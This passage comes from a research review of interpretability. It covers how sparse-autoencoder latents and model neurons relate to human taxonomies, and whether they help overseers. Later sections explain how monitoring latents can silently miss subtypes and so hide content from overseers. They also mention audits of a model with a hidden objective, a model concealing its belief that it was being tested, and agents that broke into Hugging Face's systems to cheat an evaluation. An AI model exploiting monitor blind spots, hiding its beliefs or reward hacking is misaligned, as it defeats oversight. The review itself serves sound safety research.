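The hierarchical SAE gives each of its 361 top-level latents 16 sublatents, so its graph needs no threshold. It automatically met the requirement that sublatents fire only with their parents, because its design prevents them from firing otherwise. But almost none of its sublatents were more specific than their parents, while random links would produce a more specific child half the time.

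One parent fired on kitchens and living rooms, but the pictures that most strongly activated one of its children had no recognisable theme. That child's coherence was therefore very low, which counts as generality on this measure. So the result doesn't mean that the dictionary learned a sensible taxonomy upside down. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the quality of the child latents.

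The matching-pursuit SAE rebuilt the image vectors more accurately than any other design, but no two of its latents on CLIP fired together often enough to form a usable graph. Grandien and colleagues suggest that subtracting one direction at a time keeps similar latents from firing together. If the SAE had learned to select a latent for "animal" first and then one for whatever distinguishes elephants, the two should have fired together on nearly every picture of an elephant.

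They then linked its latents by how similar their activation patterns were instead. This produced a graph of about 500 latents, but parents were active on only 12% of their children's images, and children were more specific than their parents in just 3% of pairs. So a strict threshold doesn't fully explain why the earlier graph was empty.

### Soft absorption

A parent latent can stay active and still lose strength to its child, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Take a picture that contains 3 units of the animal direction a and s units of the direction e that distinguishes elephants. If the elephant latent has absorbed half a unit of a for every unit of e, the dictionary can rebuild the picture exactly as

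3a + se = (3 − s/2)a + s(e + a/2)

As the elephant becomes clearer and s rises from 1 to 4, the animal latent falls from 2.5 to 1, even though the amount of the animal direction in the picture doesn't change. The latent remains active throughout, so the share used to build the graph stays at 1.

Grandien and colleagues looked for this pattern by correlating each parent's strength with that of its strongest child. The average correlation was positive for every design that produced a graph, but each design also had a substantial number of families with a negative correlation. Matryoshka SAEs reduce ordinary absorption but still have the soft form. Chanin and colleagues had already seen a parent latent weaken similarly in artificial data.

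The equation works only up to s = 6. Above that, the animal latent would need a negative coefficient, which an SAE doesn't allow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use this limit to argue mathematically that large dictionaries can recover parents as well as children. They assume that a child concept can be stronger than its parent, in which case the parent latent can't give up part of its direction without causing errors on some inputs. If the parent were always at least as strong as the child, as Grandien and colleagues would like, soft absorption would be easier, because the dictionary could shift part of the animal direction to the elephant latent without any error.

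A parent latent can be weak without absorption, though. In the geometry that Park and colleagues propose, the representation of an elephant is the sum of a part for "animal" and a part for the difference between "animal" and "elephant". The elephant latent would represent only the difference, which can be larger than the animal part. The negative correlations are better evidence of absorption, because a picture that shows an elephant more clearly should not register less strongly as an animal.

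### Angels among the birds

Grandien and colleagues' examples come from the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, trained on CLIP. One latent for birds has several kinds of birds below it, including chickens, which divide further into roosters, hens and eggs. There is also a latent for angels below the bird latent, probably because angels have wings and feathers. A person can see why angels are there but wouldn't call them a kind of bird. Eggs aren't a kind of chicken either, but Grandien and colleagues accept such links, including the one between tennis and tennis racket.

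Another latent, "pool", is above swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards in the hierarchy. These look nothing alike, but CLIP was trained on captions, and English uses the same word for a swimming pool and a game played on a billiard table. WordNet lists the two meanings separately. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so a dictionary trained on it would not group them for this reason.

Some links are harder to explain. One latent, automatically named "asheville", fires mainly on birds against an open sky, and its children include latents for the moon and for plants. This is the sparrow-and-sky mistake in a real dictionary. Several children of another latent, "moroccan", fire on placeholder graphics and other noise. Grandien and colleagues write that most of the hierarchies from this design make sense to a person, but they judged this by inspection, without a study of human raters.

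### What human raters said

Wittenmayer and colleagues did ask people about the hierarchy their dictionary learned. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with nested blocks on 196 small patches of each image rather than on whole images, so that it would not link cow and field just because cows stand in fields. The dictionary had 8,192 latents, and its links included both kinds and parts. For example, turtle was linked to leatherback turtle, a kind of turtle, and to turtle shell, a part of one.

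Online workers saw the top three images for each of two latents and rated how related the latents were, from 1 to 5. There were 990 linked pairs and 110 random pairs, with five ratings planned for each. The workers rated most linked pairs as mostly or fully related. Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded anyone who rated a random pair above 3, which left only raters who saw little connection between random pairs.

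The ratings show that the links aren't arbitrary, but a saddle and a horse are also closely related. For the direction of the links, the researchers turned to a language model, GPT-5.5, and showed it 1,000 linked pairs:

| GPT-5.5's judgement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| At least one latent had no consistent concept | 273 |
| Both were consistent, but neither was clearly the parent | 351 |
| Clear direction, same as in the graph | 300 |
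| Clear direction, opposite to the graph | 76 |

The paper reports an accuracy of 80%, or 300 of the 376 pairs with a clear direction. Guessing would give 50%, so the graph contains information about which latent is more general. But the model confirmed only 30% of all the links it was given, even though it was told to count parts as children. It found no clear parent in nearly half of the pairs with two consistent latents.

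The study also found evidence that specific latents represent differences from their parent concepts rather than whole concepts. One latent's direction, taken alone, had as its closest match in the vocabulary "Inspiron", a brand of computer. When the researchers added the direction of its parent, potatoes, the closest match became "baked potato", as expected if the latent contains only what distinguishes baked potatoes from other potatoes.

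### Latents that match WordNet categories

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared latents with WordNet directly. They trained an ordinary SAE with 12,288 latents on each of DINOv2's 40 layers, using the model's summary vector for the whole image. For each latent, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. They then calculated

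coverage = classes that activate the latent / all ImageNet classes in that category

A latent in layer 24 fired on seven kinds of birds. ImageNet has 59, so the latent's coverage was 7/59, or 0.12. A coverage of 1 means the latent fires on every class in the category and on none outside it.

Ninety latents in layer 36 fired on more than one class and had a coverage of 1. They matched categories such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships. DINOv2 learned without labels, so it didn't get these groups from ImageNet's class names. Earlier layers had far fewer such latents, and the summary vector in the first layers contained almost no information about the image. The paper's results show that later layers align better with the taxonomy, although its discussion section says that early layers do.

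Ninety latents are less than 1% of the dictionary. Small categories are also easier to match. For example, the whale latent needed to fire on only two classes, grey whales and killer whales. The score also penalises near misses heavily. If a latent fired on all 59 bird classes and on airliners, the smallest category containing them all would include hundreds of other classes, and coverage would drop below a tenth. A fairly good bird latent could therefore look like a failure. Olson and colleagues note this problem.

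Members of the same WordNet category often look alike, so a latent for a particular body shape could match a category without representing the concept. Distinguishing shape from concept would require testing categories whose members look different, such as musical instruments or furniture.

### Families and taxonomies in text

Other studies use text embeddings, in which a model represents a whole passage with one vector. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (2024), Ye, O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the latents form "feature families", each with a frequent general latent and several rarer specific ones. The same group's longer paper, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), gives the details.

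The researchers trained dictionaries on the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. After discarding latents with unreliable descriptions, they linked those that fired together, using a threshold of just 0.1. They kept only the strongest links that didn't form loops, and made the more frequent latent in each linked pair the parent.

Children in a real hierarchy should fire with their parent more often than with each other. In astrophysics, they fired with their parent 7 to 12 times as often, depending on the dictionary. In computer science, the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5, so in the worst case a child fired with its siblings almost as often as with its parent. Between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that a language model could describe well. O'Neill and colleagues suggested comparing the families with an astronomy thesaurus but didn't do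 so.

Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts, then tested them against three human taxonomies, covering biological species, the locations of cities, and the first letters of words. For each category, they picked the latent that best matched it on one set of texts and measured the match on another. At every level of the taxonomies, the average match was best in the two largest dictionaries. Larger dictionaries were also more likely to have latents for both a parent category and its child.

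This result is more hopeful than the earlier finding that larger dictionaries have more absorption. Peng and colleagues did see general latents get worse at first as dictionaries grew. In the dictionary with 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of those starting with "ab". In the dictionary with 2,048, it fired on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" latent fired instead. The match for "a" improved again in much larger dictionaries. Those also allowed up to 128 active latents instead of 32, and the dip disappeared when the small dictionaries could use as many. Much of the splitting may therefore come from too tight a limit on active latents.

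The test starts from a human category and searches the dictionary for its best match. It can show that latents for a species and its family both exist, but not that someone who started from the latents would find the taxonomy. Peng and colleagues started from the latents and used joint activation to find 114,762 parent-child pairs in a single dictionary. One chain leads from food to potatoes to hash browns, which are a kind of food. Another leads from music to jazz to John Coltrane, who is a musician, not a kind of jazz.

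### Why designers report better results

The designers of hierarchical dictionaries tested them mainly on language models, and their results sound better than those of Grandien and colleagues:

| | Designers' tests on language models | Grandien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | activations for tokens of text, a billion of them for the hierarchical SAE | one vector per image, or 280 per image for Gemma 4 |
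| Source of the links | usually the design itself | joint activation, except for the hierarchical SAE |
| Main measures | reconstruction, first-letter absorption, examples, a language model's judgement | specificity, similarity of siblings, consistency of activations |

Much of the difference in results comes from what was measured. Muchane and colleagues didn't measure how often a child is more specific than its parent, and their hierarchical SAE failed when tested for this on images. Many links in the forest that Luo and colleagues trained would not reach a threshold of 0.9, because parents often didn't fire when their children did. Grandien and colleagues didn't test Luo and colleagues' design or the one by Cao and colleagues.

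Even on images, the same design can do better or worse depending on the test. Grandien and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE with nested blocks ordered parents and children about as well as chance. Wittenmayer and colleagues, who trained it on about two billion image patches, found that it ordered 80% of pairs correctly, excluding those that GPT-5.5 labelled unclear.

The amount of data could matter a lot for the hierarchical SAE. Grandien and colleagues trained it on at most a few million image vectors from CLIP, and each sublatent learns only from the inputs that activate its parent. Those inputs might be too few for coherent sublatents, even though the researchers repeated the training data 100 times. The type of model seems less important, since the results were similar for Gemma 4, which is also a language model. But the researchers gave Gemma 4 only images, so the results don't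 show how its dictionaries would organise text. Applying the same measures to a dictionary trained on text would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### The same tests on an untrained network

A hierarchy in a dictionary might also come from the data rather than from anything the model has learned. One can check this by training the same kind of dictionary on a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

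A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge which highlighted words in a text activated it. In the larger Pythia models, latents from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained ones. In another control, the researchers gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. A random network can therefore produce latents with clear labels, as long as each token always has the same input vector.

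However, the latents in the random networks were simpler and usually fired on only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens. A general dog latent has to respond to "poodle", "beagle" and many other words, so such latents should be much rarer in a random network. A latent for the single word "poodle" is little evidence of what a model has learned, even if its label is perfect.

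Heap and colleagues didn't build hierarchies, and their result may not carry over to images. Pictures of whales and sharks share a blue background, and a randomised image model would probably preserve some of that similarity. Latents trained on it could then fire together and form links that look like part of a taxonomy of sea animals. Grandien and colleagues compare their scores with random choices of images, latents and links, but Olson and colleagues report no random baseline for coverage. Neither group tested a randomised image model, so it is unclear how many of their links and matches depend on what the model learned.

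## Which mismatches would hide something from an overseer?

An overseer is a person who reads a model's internal activity to check what the model is doing. A mismatch between a feature dictionary and a human taxonomy matters to an overseer when it gives them a false belief about what the model represents, and the worst mismatches leave them nothing to inspect. Many others wouldn't matter. If a dictionary puts angels under birds, someone who searches for angels still finds them. Simple classifiers have detected known concepts more reliably than latents have in practical tests, but latents have been more useful to auditors who didn't yet know what they were looking for.

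### What a reader would get wrong

Each kind of mismatch leads to a different mistake:

| Mismatch | What the reader sees | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A general latent doesn't fire on some subtypes | no activity | the concept is absent |
| One latent joins things that people keep apart | activity, labelled as one of them | the wrong one is present |
| A category has no human name | activity, with the nearest familiar label | the category has the same limits as the familiar word |
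| The structure isn't a tree | several separate latents | the concepts have no further relation |
| The dictionary doesn't rebuild part of the activation | nothing | there is nothing more to read |

A misleading label is easier to catch than a latent that fails to fire, because the reader can open the text where the mislabeled latent fires. If a fraud latent is inactive on a passage about fraud, the reader has no particular reason to check that passage, since most passages have nothing to do with fraud.

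### A latent that is silent on the largest subtype

Suppose that a company uses a fraud latent to find requests for help with fraud. The real requests fall into five subtypes, and the latent never fires on the most common one:

| Subtype | Share of real cases | Share of a test set without fake invoices | Does the latent fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoices | 40% | 0% | no |
| Phishing messages | 30% | 50% | yes |
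| False insurance claims | 15% | 25% | yes |
| Investment scams | 10% | 17% | yes |
| Forged documents | 5% | 8% | yes |

The latent misses at least 40% of the real cases, but it can still detect every case in the test set, so the test can fail to reveal the misses.

A general latent could quite plausibly fail to fire on its largest subtype. Absorption can stop it from firing on a subtype only if the dictionary also has a latent for that subtype. As a dictionary grows, common concepts get their own latents before rare ones do, so the general latent may stop firing on the common subtypes first.

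Random sampling is unlikely to miss a gap this large. A random sample of ten real cases would leave out fake invoices only 0.6% of the time, although it would leave out forged documents 60% of the time. The large gap stays hidden when people write the test examples themselves and don't think of fake invoices, or when the mix of requests changes after the test.

A summary score can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Researchers often use the AUC, the chance that a positive example scores higher than a negative one, with ties counting as half. If the fraud latent fires on 60% of the fraud cases and on no harmless text, its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A noisy latent that works moderately well on all five subtypes could have the same score.

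The dictionary still has a latent for fake invoices that fires on those requests, so an overseer who also watches that latent can catch them. But the overseer needs a reliable taxonomy of the latents to know which specific ones belong under fraud.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a real example of this kind of gap in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and a dictionary of about 131,000 latents had one labeled "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC was 0.99 on English text but fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test into French. Guessing would give 0.5. They also tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent fired most strongly on the English version and didn't fire on the French one at all.

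French is not a subtype of living room, and the researchers didn't report whether another latent had taken over the French cases. So the example shows that the latent didn't fire, but not that absorption was the cause. Someone who relied on the label would miss the French cases either way.

### Labels that cover too little or the wrong thing

The latent for "pool" that combines swimming pools with billiards is harmless, but a similar combination could give an overseer many false alarms. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron, one of the model's own units, in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in texts about who wrote the Gospel of John. If an overseer monitored this neuron for signs of hacking, and the Gospel came up 19 times as often as the program,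 95% of the alerts would be false.

The automated description of this neuron doesn't mention John. It describes when the neuron activates, but the two uses share the word that the neuron adds. A reader with only the description would expect neither use.

Other categories have no name in any human language. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow, but no English word covers the whole set, and a labeller would probably write "DIY". Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. If it were labelled "Titanic", an overseer could mistake its weak activity on a text about steam engines for a reference to the shipwreck.

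A label can also be wrong when the category has a name. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian items with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who searched the labels for Italy would not have found it. In another task, the best single latent for identifying headlines published while Barack Obama was president had an AUC of 0.782, but its label referred to strings of numbers and mathematical notation. The latent predicted the answer fairly well without representing anything a person would mean by the category.

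Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such problems to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon. Researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

A large dictionary carries the same risk. Suppose each of 131,000 latents fired at random on half of all prompts. About two would still fire on all of eight harmful prompts and none of eight harmless ones. Real latents fire much less often, so the number would differ, but a latent picked from thousands of candidates needs testing on new examples. Meloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

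### The circle of weekdays

Some concepts have an order that a tree cannot represent. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as finding that several latents together appear to rebuild a single feature with more than one dimension.

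If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighboring days are about 51 degrees (360/7) apart. The cosine between Monday and another day is then 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A tree with all seven under "day of the week" treats every pair as equally distant. Dividing the tree into working days and the weekend doesn't help, because this separates Friday from Saturday and Sunday from Monday.

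Training a sparse autoencoder tends to hide the circle. The dictionary could describe the circle with two perpendicular axes, using two latents per axis because coefficients can't be negative. Representing Tuesday would then take coefficients of 0.62 and 0.78, a total of 1.40. With a separate latent for each day, it takes a single coefficient of 1. A penalty on activity therefore favors seven latents, and a reader sees seven correct labels with no sign of their order.

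If the model uses the circle to count days, going two days ahead is the same rotation from any starting day. An overseer studying how the model gets from Saturday to a deadline two days later would find latents for Saturday and Monday, but none for the rotation. In a dictionary with only the four axis latents, the one that points at Monday would also fire at 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and the overseer might label it "start of the week".

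Li and colleagues looked for another non-tree structure, in which the same step connects different pairs of concepts. For example, the step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. Their first search, among the latents of Gemma-2-2B, found mostly noise. In the model's activations, the pattern became much clearer after they removed directions unrelated to meaning. One of these directions represented word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names.

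They also grouped about 16,000 latents by how often they fired in the same stretch of 256 tokens. With two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English text. With three, the English group split roughly into short messages and dialogue, and long scientific papers. Latents in the same group also tended to point in similar directions, far more than chance would predict. So the broadest division in this analysis is by kind of document, whereas WordNet's is by kind of thing. Grouping latents that fire in the same stretch of text probably contributes to this, since each stretch usually comes from one document.

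These structures need not make a model unreadable. In July 2024, Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, as long as the features still combine linearly. Someone reading the model would then look at groups of latents instead of single ones, but it would be hard to know which latents belong together because the dictionary doesn't record this.

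### What the dictionary does not rebuild

In all the mismatches so far, the dictionary contains the information, but in an awkward form. A dictionary also leaves out part of each activation, and relabelling or regrouping the latents can't recover that part.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured what this can cost, in results that they published in March 2025. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's activations to recognise prompts in which a user intends harm. They trained the same kind of probe on the activations as rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, then compared the two:

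| Dictionary | Loss in score on familiar kinds of prompts | Loss in score on new kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, as released | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, with further training on chats | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The probe on the original activations had an AUC above 0.999 on the new prompts, so it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons. A loss of 0.048 in AUC raises this to about 1 in 20. Testing only on familiar kinds of prompts would hardly have revealed the problem, because the loss there was so small. Similarly, a test set without fake invoices would not reveal the gap in the fraud latent.

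A dictionary can also rebuild an activation with latents that nobody can interpret. Smith and colleagues point out that some latents fire on more than 10% of tokens and often have no clear meaning. The usual measure of interpretability averages over all latents, so it gives these frequent latents no more weight than latents that almost never fire.

In an invented example, a dictionary has 99,000 latents with clear labels, each firing on one token in 100,000, and 1,000 latents with no clear meaning, each firing on 5% of tokens. The dictionary is 99% readable by the usual average, which counts every latent equally. But on a typical token, about 50 unreadable latents are active and only one readable one, so the overseer can't interpret about 98% of the active latents. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires.

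### Latents against simple probes

Smith and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether they could detect harmful intent better using latents than with an ordinary probe. They expected a few meaningful latents to be unaffected by accidental patterns in the training data, and so work better on new kinds of prompts. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test included harmful prompts that look innocent, innocent prompts that look harmful, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) absent from training.

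The ordinary probe was almost perfect. A single latent from the released dictionaries did much worse and couldn't separate the training examples properly. Combinations of about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the dictionaries further on chats closed about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations, which resemble the mismatches above. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or people may define it too loosely. The dictionary may distort the relevant concepts or lack some of them. It may also represent accidental patterns just as clearly as the relevant concepts, so using only a few latents gives no special protection against those patterns. The ordinary probe succeeded, so the activations do contain a usable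 direction for harmful intent that the dictionary didn't isolate.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, logical entailment or basketball players. For each task, they chose the latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on up to 128 of them. They then tested whether adding this method to a set of five standard ones improved results. With plenty of balanced training data, the latents looked like the best choice on 14 tasks, but using them on those tasks made the average result slightly worse. The latents also didn't help on average with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On tests that changed the language or style of the examples, they often did worse than an ordinary probe.

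Overall, the latents beat the standard methods on 2.2% of the datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the latents could use every token of a prompt and the standard methods only the last one. It fell to 8.7% after the researchers gave the standard methods a good way to use all the tokens too. In their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, two of the researchers call the results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post.

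Latents are at a disadvantage in this comparison. A dictionary computes them from the activation, so they can't contain more information than the activation does, and a linear probe can use any direction in it. Latents could do better only by steering the classifier toward patterns that generalise better. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a small advantage. The interpretability company Goodfire argues that such comparisons use clean labels and stable data, and so may underestimate how useful latents are in practice. This objection applies only partly here, because both groups tested new kinds of data and Kantamneni and colleagues also tested wrong labels.

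None of these studies measures how much a mismatch between taxonomies harms oversight. The living-room example comes closest because it links a specific gap in a latent to a drop in detection, but it is a single case with no overseer. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight sparse autoencoder designs, including a Matryoshka SAE, which reduces absorption. The newer designs were slightly better at detection, but the difference was not statistically significant. If absorption were a major cause of missed cases, we would expect the Matryoshka SAE to do noticeably better. However, the main comparison used 16 latents per task, so when a general latent failed to fire, a classifier could compensate by adding several specific ones, which a person watching only one latent can't do.

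### Where latents have helped

Both groups found latents useful for checking datasets. When Smith and colleagues looked for latents that separated their harmful prompts from the harmless ones, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded without learning anything about harm. They removed this and similar differences before the main comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited from data that latents had helped to clean.

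Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. They then had three large language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent was more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels. But the researchers later found that they could also have identified the wrong labels with an ordinary probe, by reading the examples on which it disagreed with the dataset.

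The best-known success is an auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues, which Li and colleagues summarise. The organisers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged separate teams to discover it. One team looked at the latents that activated on prompts about "potentially concerning behaviors". The team then read the training examples that activated one of those latents and quickly identified the objective.

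In this exercise, the team used the latent to find relevant text and drew its evidence from that text. A latent that misses some cases can still be useful for this kind of search, even if it misses too many to be a good alarm. If a latent fires on 60% of cases, an auditor who looks at five random cases has a 99% chance of seeing it fire at least once, but an alarm based on the same latent would miss 40% of cases.

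Auditors also have newer tools that don't use a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

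A description in words can combine concepts freely, so it doesn't depend on which latents a dictionary contains. But it still has to use words people know, so a category without a name would again get the nearest familiar description. Training also doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true, which is one reason to check them by other means.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward this kind of practical work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more attention to monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic found to be much better than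 earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

### Are the model's own neurons easier to read?

Some researchers now propose reading the model's own neurons instead of a learned dictionary. For each token, a neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the activation. Interpretability researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped make the case against neurons and now argues that it was mostly wrong.

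Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says these figures depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single job. For example, the Titanic neuron has one job only if steam engines count as part of the Titanic topic.

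Shone and Dunlap reach a compatible result by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron can still have unrelated uses in different texts, as the neuron for John does. An overseer can often tell these uses apart from the context, but not from a fixed label.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues followed Cammarata's essay with detailed measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). Part of this model is made up of "experts", blocks of neurons, and only some of these blocks run on any one token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the active expert neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

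Random text provides an easy test of a neuron's description. The description "vehicles" would separate a car neuron's passages from most random ones, but that wouldn't show whether the neuron also fires on lorries or fails to fire on electric cars. Passages about closely related concepts would test that.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown that a description using neurons can be as sparse as one using latents. But even a small share of a large model's neurons can be a lot to read. On the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reported how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000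 to about 286,000. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active latents per token, but they covered only one layer, while the neuron counts cover every layer.

Another reply concerns the sample of text that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability partly because models can behave in new ways in unexpected situations. A neuron with one clear job in ordinary text might have another in situations the sample doesn't include. This is the missing-subtype problem again, and changing the unit of analysis doesn't solve it.

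Neurons avoid some of the mismatches. Studying them doesn't require a second network trained to keep few units active, so that source of absorption disappears. Together, the neurons in a block also account for everything the block adds to the activation, although the model's attention layers add information too. But a model can still have either general or specific neurons for a concept. Cammarata trained versions of an image model that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones instead had many neurons for specific cars. An overseer of the larger model might therefore have no single neuron to watch for cars, much as large dictionaries can lack a latent that fires on all dogs. The 90% figure doesn't address this, because it concerns whether each neuron has one job, not how the jobs relate to each other.

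Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than probes trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that a model had learned in further training.

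### A probe needs someone to think of the concept

If labelled examples work best, an overseer may not need the model's taxonomy, because the human category determines what a probe is trained to detect. To build a fraud probe, people label examples of every kind of fraud they care about, and training finds a direction that separates these from other text. The model can have one representation of fraud or five, as long as a single direction covers them all.

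For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking from a model's activations. Reward hacking, which researchers had already named, means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes use little enough compute to run while the model is working.

But people can build a probe only for a concept someone has already thought of, and its examples cover only the subtypes people have imagined or seen. Goodfire describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. This was reward hacking, but few people would have thought to include such a case in a probe's examples. A probe might still recognise it, as the probe for harmful intent recognised new kinds of prompts,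 but we would have to test it on such cases to know.

Nobody can label examples of a concept that nobody has thought of. Smith and colleagues give this as a reason many people expect methods such as sparse autoencoders, which can find things nobody was looking for, to be useful for safety. In the auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues, the team could name the hidden objective once it had read the right training examples. But if people had no concept for the category, an overseer would have to learn it before naming it.

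## Can people learn categories that a model has and they lack?

The best-known attempt to teach people a model's own categories is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). The researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, which plays better than any person, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. All four then solved a larger share of puzzles, but there was no untaught comparison group, so the improvement may have other causes. Other researchers have trained new words into language models and asked the models to define them, though mostly for concepts that people already had. People will rarely need such teaching if capable learners end up with the same categories anyway, but the evidence on whether they do is divided.

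### Finding a concept without a label

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. To choose a move, it combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, which yields one preferred line of play and many worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that the preferred line often contains more of some concept, such as control of space, and looked for a direction v that represents it. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations after t moves of the better and the worse line, the problem is to

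minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and making it small leaves most entries at zero. A vector of zeros would also meet the conditions as written, so in practice the two lines must differ by some minimum amount. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The calculation uses no human labels.

To favor concepts that people might lack, the researchers used positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They also chose layers in which AlphaZero's games varied along more directions than grandmasters' games did (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer).

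The researchers then filtered the results twice. The first filter kept only concepts that a weaker network, the student, could learn from examples. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's plan from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they did so on random test positions as well as on prototypes. Training on prototypes may therefore improve chess play in general, as well as teach a particular concept.

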